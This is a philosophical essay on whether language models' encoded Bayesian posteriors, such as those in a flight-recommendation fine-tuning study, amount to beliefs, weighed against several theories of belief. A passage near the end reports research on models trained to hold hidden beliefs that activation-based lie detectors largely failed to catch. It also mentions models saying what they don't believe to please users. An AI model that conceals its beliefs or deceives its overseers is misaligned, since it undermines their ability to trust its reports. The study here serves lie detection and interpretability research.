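The hidden variable in the flight-recommendation study is a better candidate for a belief, because it is something a good assistant needs to know. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues examined models that recommend one of three flights in each of five rounds. The flights differ in price, duration, number of stops and departure time. After each recommendation, the model learns which flight the user prefers. The user always picks the flight with the highest utility,

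U = Σₖ *o*ₖθₖ,

where *o*ₖ is the flight's value on feature *k* and θₖ is how much the user likes or dislikes that feature. The model never sees the θ's. An ideal assistant keeps a posterior over them, updates it after every choice, and recommends the flight with the highest expected utility.

The researchers compared two fine-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B. One had learned from the ideal assistant's recommendations, including its early mistakes, and the other from the flights users actually preferred. The first matched the ideal assistant's recommendation 84% of the time and the second 69%. Probes also recovered the posterior more accurately from the first. Probes alone could not show whether either model used the posterior, so the researchers then intervened on the models.

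For each preference, such as a liking for low prices, they averaged the model's activations from the 500 conversations in which the ideal assistant most strongly believed the user had that preference. They then mixed this average in equal parts with the model's activations in another conversation, across 33 tokens and eight layers. If the model uses the belief, its recommendation should change when an ideal assistant with the new belief would change its own, and otherwise stay the same. With both kinds of case weighted equally, the model trained on the ideal assistant's recommendations responded correctly 77% of the time, and the other model 52%, which is close to chance. Random edits of the same size had almost no effect.

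This is good evidence that the first model makes some use of what it encodes about the user. But the 500 conversations may have had more in common than the user's preference, so the edit may have changed other things too. The researchers also tested only strong preferences for one feature at a time, not small changes in probability. Changing a single token at a single layer had no effect, so they suspect the information is spread out. In the upper layers, probes could still decode the belief, but edits no longer changed the recommendation.

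Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues also bypassed the models' own decision-making by feeding the decoded beliefs into the expected-utility formula. Agreement with the ideal assistant rose from 84% to 86% for the first model and from 69% to 78% for the second. The first model was already choosing about as well as its decoded beliefs allowed, while the second encoded useful information about the user that its choices did not fully reflect.

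### One posterior behind reports and choices

A model could have a belief, in both senses, about a user's preference for cheap flights. The preference is a hidden state of the process that produces the user's choices, so an ideal observer's posterior over it is a belief state. "This user would rather save money than time" is also a proposition about a person, which could be true or false regardless of what is said in the conversation. A model's posterior over a named unknown like this would come closest to satisfying both senses if it guided the model's reports as well as its choices. Matching Bayes' rule would make it a belief in the first sense, and its effects on the model's statements, bets and recommendations would give it much of the role that a credence has in a person.

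The existing studies each cover part of this. Smolin and Wilder found that one number can account for both reports and choices, but did not look for it inside the models. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues found an encoded posterior that affects choices, but did not ask the models how likely any preference was. Researchers could combine the two approaches by editing the encoded probability that a user would rather save money, then asking the model for three things: the probability of that proposition, a decision on a bet that gains two points if it is true and loses one if it is false, and a recommendation between a cheap flight and a fast one. If wrongly recommending either flight is equally bad, the results should be as follows.

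| Encoded probability after the edit | Stated probability | Bet | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | Decline | Fast flight |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | Accept | Fast flight |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | Accept | Cheap flight |

The middle row is the most demanding because a credence of 0.4 should change only the bet. An edit that made the model favour anything to do with low prices would tend to change the recommendation too. If the edit changed the stated probability but not the bet or the recommendation, the model would seem to have one state for talking about the user and another for acting.

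The users in the flight study are simulated, and their preferences affect only which flight they pick. In that respect, the preferences are like the hidden states of the small HMMs. A real traveller's preferences also affect what they say, what they complain about and what they regret, and these can conflict. Suppose a traveller insists that price doesn't matter but always picks the cheapest flight. A model that predicts this person's words well should predict more claims that price doesn't matter. If it also recommends the cheap flight, and gives a high probability when someone else asks whether this traveller cares about price, then its estimate of the preference is separate from its forecast of what the traveller will say.

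## What theories of belief say about belief states

Whether such an estimate would be a belief depends on what a belief is. Philosophers have several theories, which differ on what else a belief state would need to count as a belief.

### Starting from possibilities

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker treated a person's beliefs as a single overall state rather than a list of sentences the person accepts. This state leaves some possible worlds open and rules out the rest. On this view, a proposition is a set of possible worlds, and a person believes it if it is true in every world that their state leaves open.

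A belief state already has nearly this form. In the Zero-One-Random process, an observer who has seen a single 1 gives the hidden states SR, S0 and S1 probabilities of 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The observer has ruled out S1, and so believes whatever is true in both remaining states. This doesn't require a sentence in the observer's head. Negations and combinations of propositions need nothing extra, because they are other sets of the same states. The probabilities also show how likely each remaining state is.

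This is the best philosophical case for treating belief states as beliefs. It also removes the puzzle of whether the small transformers are certain that the process is in SR or only certain that it will produce a random bit, then a 0, then a 1, repeatedly. If being in SR consists only of producing those tokens, the two claims are true in exactly the same possible worlds, so on this view they are the same proposition.

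But the view requires more than a distribution. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) quotes Stalnaker's 1984 definition of belief: someone believes that P if they are disposed to do things that would get them what they want, provided that P and their other beliefs are true. Stalnaker also defines desire in terms of belief, so a system has both or neither.

This definition limits which possibilities can count as the system's own. An analyst can describe a fair coin with two hidden states, Left and Right, but no action would turn out better in a Left world than in a Right one, so nothing could be disposed to act as if Left were true. Similarly, a network that only predicts the game with swapped coins outputs probabilities for the next token, and any output does equally well in two worlds that contain the same tokens, whichever coin the person is holding. At best, then,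 the network has beliefs about tokens, and even that assumes it has something like a desire to predict well.

To have a belief about the coin, the network would need an action whose success depends on which coin is in use. Suppose it can also press one of two buttons, and a light comes on only if the button matches the coin. If the network is disposed to turn on the light, and presses whichever button its belief state favours, the belief state has the role that Stalnaker's definition requires.

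The flight-recommendation model comes close to this, because recommending a cheap flight pleases the user only if the user prefers cheap flights. But the belief we attribute to the model depends on the desire we attribute to it. A model that wanted to send customers to a budget airline would recommend the cheap flight whatever it believed about the user. The model's recommendations change with the user's apparent preferences, which counts against its having that desire.

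A well-known problem with the possible-worlds view is that it implies anyone who believes 2 + 2 = 4 believes every truth of arithmetic, because all these truths hold in every possible world. The view therefore works much better for uncertainty about coins or travellers than for uncertainty about a long sum.

### Credence and choice

Decision theorists make the connection with action more precise. In the tradition Frank Ramsey began in 1926, an agent's credences are the numbers that, together with its utilities, account for its preferences. In Richard Jeffrey's version, propositions have both credences and utilities, and even a complete set of preferences usually fits more than one assignment of credences and utilities.

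Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that researchers can find a language model's beliefs this way, because it isn't clear that models have preferences. They also argued in 2024 that models do no long-term planning and have few ways of affecting the world, but this is no longer true of models that work as agents.

Payment is another problem. An experimenter can get people to report their credences honestly by paying someone who reports a probability of *x* a sum of 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if the event happens and 1 − *x*² dollars if it doesn't. Someone with a credence of *c* expects to earn

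1 − *c*(1 − *x*)² − (1 − *c*)*x*²,

which is highest when *x* = *c*. With a credence of 0.7, for example, reporting 0.7 earns 79 cents on average and reporting 1 earns only 70. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a language model can't receive the money and may not care about it.

Pre-training uses a rule of the same kind, though, which shows what sort of credence a predictor could have. The usual penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual next token, and the expected penalty is lowest when the network gives each token its true probability given the preceding tokens. After heads, heads, tails in the game without swaps, the posterior for coin A is 0.8 and the chance of another heads is 0.68. A network that gives heads a probability of 0.68 has an expected penalty of 0.63, while one that gives it 0.8 has an expected penalty of 0.67. Training therefore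 rewards the network for predicting the chance of heads, not the probability of the coin, so its outputs, if they are bets at all, are bets on tokens.

On the decision-theoretic view, a number that researchers decode from activations is a credence only if it affects choices as a credence would. In the upper layers of the flight model, researchers could still decode a posterior with probes, but editing it no longer changed the recommendation, so the posterior in those layers would not count as a credence. A system could also have a credence without storing it as a number, provided its choices fitted that credence. The best models in Smolin and Wilder's study chose much as this view requires, although the bets were hypothetical.

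### What a predictor can know

The best-known argument against beliefs in language models is that they only predict text. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) imagines Alice asking which country is south of Rwanda. Bob, a human, and BOT, a simple question-answering system, both say Burundi. Bob could look it up, ask someone who knows or argue the point, whereas the language model inside BOT only estimates which words are likely to come next. Knowing that "Burundi" is likely to come next is not the same as knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda, just as knowing that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" doesn't amount to knowing a fact about the world.

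Shanahan applies this only to the bare model. A larger system could in principle have beliefs if it could update them using evidence from the world. Shanahan thinks talk of belief would be less problematic for a system that formed hypotheses about an image, checked them, and learned not to repeat the false ones. Shanahan doesn't think fine-tuning on human ratings makes much difference, because the result is still a model of likely text, skewed towards text that raters approve of.

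Herrmann and Levinstein reply that a system's training goal does not determine how it achieves that goal. They give the full argument in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023). An investor who cares only about profit still has beliefs about companies, because those beliefs help her make money. A model trained only to predict text might likewise track truths about the world because this helps with prediction. In some environments there is no pressure to form accurate beliefs, or even pressure against forming any beliefs, so Levinstein and Herrmann don't claim that a model must track truths and treat the question as largely empirical.

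Experiments on belief states support this reply. Shanahan writes that no mechanism in a bare model can be sensitive to whether the text it predicts is true. Yet transformers trained only to predict strings generated by HMMs learned to encode the probability of each hidden state, and in at least one case they kept distinctions that made no difference to the next token. "It only predicts the next token" describes the training signal and the output well, but it describes little of the computation between them.

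Training a model to predict tokens favours tracking whatever the tokens depend on, which may not be what the words are about. Tokens produced by coin flips depend on the coin, while a flat-earther's sentences about the Earth depend on the flat-earther's opinions. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that text can connect a model to cats, because cats caused people to write about them. The flat-earther's sentences also have causes, but one of them is the writer's mistake, so a model can track where the sentences come from without tracking whether they are true.

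*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* also suggests training a probe on graded probabilities, unlike the usual truth probes. Researchers would describe an urn with six yellow balls and four purple ones, and train the probe to give "The ball drawn is purple" a score of 0.4. They could then describe the two-coin game in English, list the results heads, heads, tails, and check whether the probe gives "Coin A is in use" a score of 0.8. If it did, a representation that works for ordinary sentences would also match an ideal observer's posterior.

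### Correct only if true

Hofweber and colleagues object that a belief is correct only if it is true, whereas the states of a pre-trained model are correct if they help with prediction. A false belief may be useful, for instance by giving someone confidence, but it is still defective.

A posterior can go wrong in two ways. The network may miscalculate it, or a correctly calculated posterior may still give the wrong coin the higher probability. After heads, heads, tails, an ideal observer gives coin A a probability of 0.8 even if the person is holding coin B. This is correct as a belief state, but as a credence it is reasonable but inaccurate, since an accurate credence in a falsehood would be close to 0.

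Prediction does penalise this kind of inaccuracy. If the coin is B, giving heads a probability of 0.68 has an expected penalty of 0.99 on the next flip, compared with 0.50 for a forecast of 0.2. Hofweber and colleagues can reply that accuracy matters here only as a means to better prediction. The transformers trained on five parallel processes illustrate this. When noise made the processes depend on one another, the networks at first still encoded them as independent. This was false, but by the standard of prediction it was an error only insofar as it made the forecasts worse. Where the noise was heavy, the networks later corrected it.

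The main question is whether something useful only as a means can have its own standard of correctness. Hearts evolved because they helped animals survive and reproduce, but a heart that pumps badly is defective even if its owner has many offspring. Teleological theories of representation extend this reasoning to mental states. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that these theories also apply to neural networks, because training selects weights much as evolution selects traits.

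If they are right, a state that training selected because it tracks the coin is wrong when it favours the wrong coin, even though the goal of training was prediction. I think this answers the objection in its general form, but it doesn't imply that a model has beliefs about everything its text mentions. In the flat-earther's passage, the state that tracks the writer is correct if the writer is a flat-earther, whatever the shape of the Earth.

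Hofweber and colleagues think that training for truthfulness could supply the missing standard, but that training on text that is true only by luck could not. They admit that human raters can reward only what they believe is true. A model could therefore learn to track the raters' opinions, much as it tracks the flat-earther's.

### Content and attitude

Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske hold that a believer needs an internal state with the right content and the right role. They and others have proposed conditions for a state to have content, and Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet the main ones.

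Belief states in small transformers meet several of these conditions too. Interventions on the encoded distribution change the output, the geometry of the encoding matches the relations among the correct belief states, and the encoding developed through training that rewarded good predictions. Dretske's condition is more demanding. He holds that a state carries the information that P only if the probability of P, given that state, is 1. After 1, 0, 1 in the Zero-One-Random process, the belief state meets this condition for "the process is in SR". A posterior of 0.8 for coin A does not meet it for "the coin is A", and in Mess3 no belief state carries the information that the process is in a particular state. Other philosophers require only that the state make P more probable, so a rise from 0.5 to 0.8 is enough.

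Chalmers stresses that a state with the right content might still be a desire or a supposition rather than a belief. For instance, a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. Someone who decoded only "70 degrees" from its circuits could not tell whether this was a reading or a target without finding out what causes the value to change and how it affects the thermostat's behavior.

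It is fairly easy to rule out that a small predictor's belief state is a desire, because new tokens change the state as evidence should, and the network does nothing to bring about one hidden state instead of another. Supposition is harder to rule out. A person who has seen heads, heads, tails and supposes that the coin is B will say that heads has a 20% chance, then go back to saying 68% when the supposition ends. To tell belief from supposition, researchers need a system that can both believe and suppose.

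Researchers could give a language model the same three results and ask it to forecast the next flip supposing that the coin is B. They could then ask it to bet on which coin is really in use. If one encoded distribution shifted to B for the forecast, while another stayed at 0.8 for A and determined the bet, the second would be the better candidate for a belief.

Chalmers also offers a less demanding notion, the generalised propositional attitude, which does not require a mind. Its content can be a set of possible worlds or a map-like structure instead of a sentence-like one. A transformer's belief state very plausibly qualifies, but Chalmers also includes thermostats, so calling a belief state an attitude in this sense is a modest claim.

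### Information cut off from reasoning

The human brain also carries information that people do not believe in the ordinary sense. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, calls the states that carry it subdoxastic, roughly "below belief". In experiments by Julesz, people viewed a pattern of random dots with each eye. When one section of one pattern was shifted slightly to the side, they saw that section in front of or behind the rest. Their visual systems must have registered the shift, but they could not report it and believed only that some of the dots looked closer.

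Stich argues that beliefs differ from these states in two ways. People can normally become aware of their beliefs and report them, and they can combine almost any belief with others to reach new conclusions. Suppose you believe that if a certain grammatical rule holds, Chomsky is mistaken. If you also believe that the rule holds, you will probably conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. But if your brain only uses the rule to process language, you will not draw that conclusion.

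The belief state of a small transformer is subdoxastic by this standard, because it only helps to predict tokens. Stich's example suggests a test for language models. Researchers could describe an HMM to a model, show it a long string of letters from that HMM, and check that its activations encode a high probability for state 2. They could then tell it that the password is "blue" if the process is in state 2 and "green" otherwise, and ask for the password. The model might work out the state afresh from the letters, so they should also edit the encoded posterior and see whether the password changes.

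Stich also discusses an experiment in which Hess showed men two almost identical photographs of a young woman, one retouched to enlarge her pupils. The men found her more attractive in the retouched one but could not say why. Some might have noticed the pupils if Hess had asked about them, but Stich thinks the question would have led them to form a new belief rather than report one they already had. Similarly, a model's correct answer about a hidden state would not show that the posterior it used for prediction was already a belief.

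A state can also have one of Stich's two marks of belief without the other. *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, a Brains blog post with the same title as Stich's paper, describes a hypothetical person who can consciously judge that a grammatical rule holds but is not disposed to draw the conclusion about Chomsky. If consciousness is what separates beliefs from subdoxastic states, a model could pass the password test and still not have a belief.

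Gilbert Harman argued that states like these are beliefs. He held that people infer how far away things are from cues such as overlapping surfaces, and that this inference starts from the stimulation of the retina. Because he thought inference uses beliefs as its data, he saw reason to say that perceivers believe even those stimulations. One could argue in the same way that a transformer's belief states must be beliefs because Bayes' rule is a form of inference. Stich accepts that there may be inference deep in perception but denies that only beliefs can take part in it. If Stich is right, even perfect Bayesian updating does not make a state a belief. The disagreement is about more than words, because if we called both kinds of state "beliefs", we would need a new term for the ones that people can report and reason from freely.

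Neuroscientists and philosophers have had a similar dispute about active inference, a theory associated with Karl Friston. On this theory, the brain keeps probability distributions over the causes of what it senses, updates them roughly by Bayes' rule, and selects actions that fit its expectations. Proponents call these distributions "beliefs" or "Bayesian beliefs", but many of the distributions concern details of perception or bodily control that a person has no opinion about.

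The difference in meaning is clearer with desires. Active inference models often represent a preference as a prior expectation, so an animal that needs warmth "expects" to be warm and acts to become warm. In ordinary terms, an animal shivering in the snow believes that it is cold and wants to be warm. Defenders of the theory can reply that "belief" is a technical term here, and that some of the distributions work like ordinary beliefs while others work like desires. This seems right to me, and it applies to transformers too. A probability distribution can be a belief in the ordinary sense, but it isn't automatically one.

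### The whole pattern of behaviour

Interpretationists care less about what is inside a system. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) defines interpretationism as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by the hypothesis that it is rational and has them. Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett held versions of this view. Dispositionalists similarly hold that to believe something is to be disposed to behave as if it were true.

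On either view, finding a posterior inside a network is not enough to show that the network has beliefs, and a system could have beliefs without one. A table of seven belief states and their forecasts explains everything that an ideal predictor of the Zero-One-Random process does, so attributing beliefs and desires to the predictor would add little. Lederman and Mahowald think language models are different. A model can invent a name for something new, and the name can't have got its reference from the training text. This is easier to explain if the model has beliefs and intentions than if it only passes on what people have written, as a library does.

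Goldstein and Levinstein consider unstable answers potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs. If a small change in wording alters a model's answers, it is hard to see them as expressing one view of the world. They suggest in reply that each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs, or that the model might have a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes say things it doesn't believe.

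A posterior over sources could also produce unstable answers, without separate agents or lies. Suppose again that five in a hundred writers are flat-earthers. After an opening that suggests nothing about the writer, the probability that "The Earth is" continues with "flat" is

0.05 × 0.97 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.06.

After the opening that is 100 times as likely to come from a flat-earther, the forecast is 0.82. Both forecasts are correct, and their difference does not come from evidence about the Earth. Evidence that the model has a belief about the Earth would have to come from answers and choices that stay the same when the apparent speaker changes but shift when the model learns something relevant to the Earth's shape.

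Explaining a model's unstable answers as lies requires independent evidence of what the model believes, which is hard to get. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four lie detectors on 13 reasoning models trained to hold hidden beliefs. Cooney had verified these beliefs in the models' written reasoning and shown that they carried over to other tasks. With ordinary models prompted to lie, all four detectors worked better on the more capable ones. On the 13 trained models, the detectors that used activations or token probabilities did much worse. A judge that read the models' reasoning still reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the verification favoured beliefs that were visible in that reasoning. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what models believe.

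Some models may have no definite belief on a question. Chalmers suggests that a model whose verdict depends on the prompt may be in something like what Eric Schwitzgebel calls in-between believing, where a person's dispositions only partly fit a belief. In-between believing differs from having a middling credence. An observer who gives each coin a probability of 0.5 has a definite attitude, and will treat bets on the two coins as equally good. But a model that gives "flat" a probability of 0.82 in one conversation and 0.06 in another does not have a credence of 0.44, the average of the two, that the Earth is flat.
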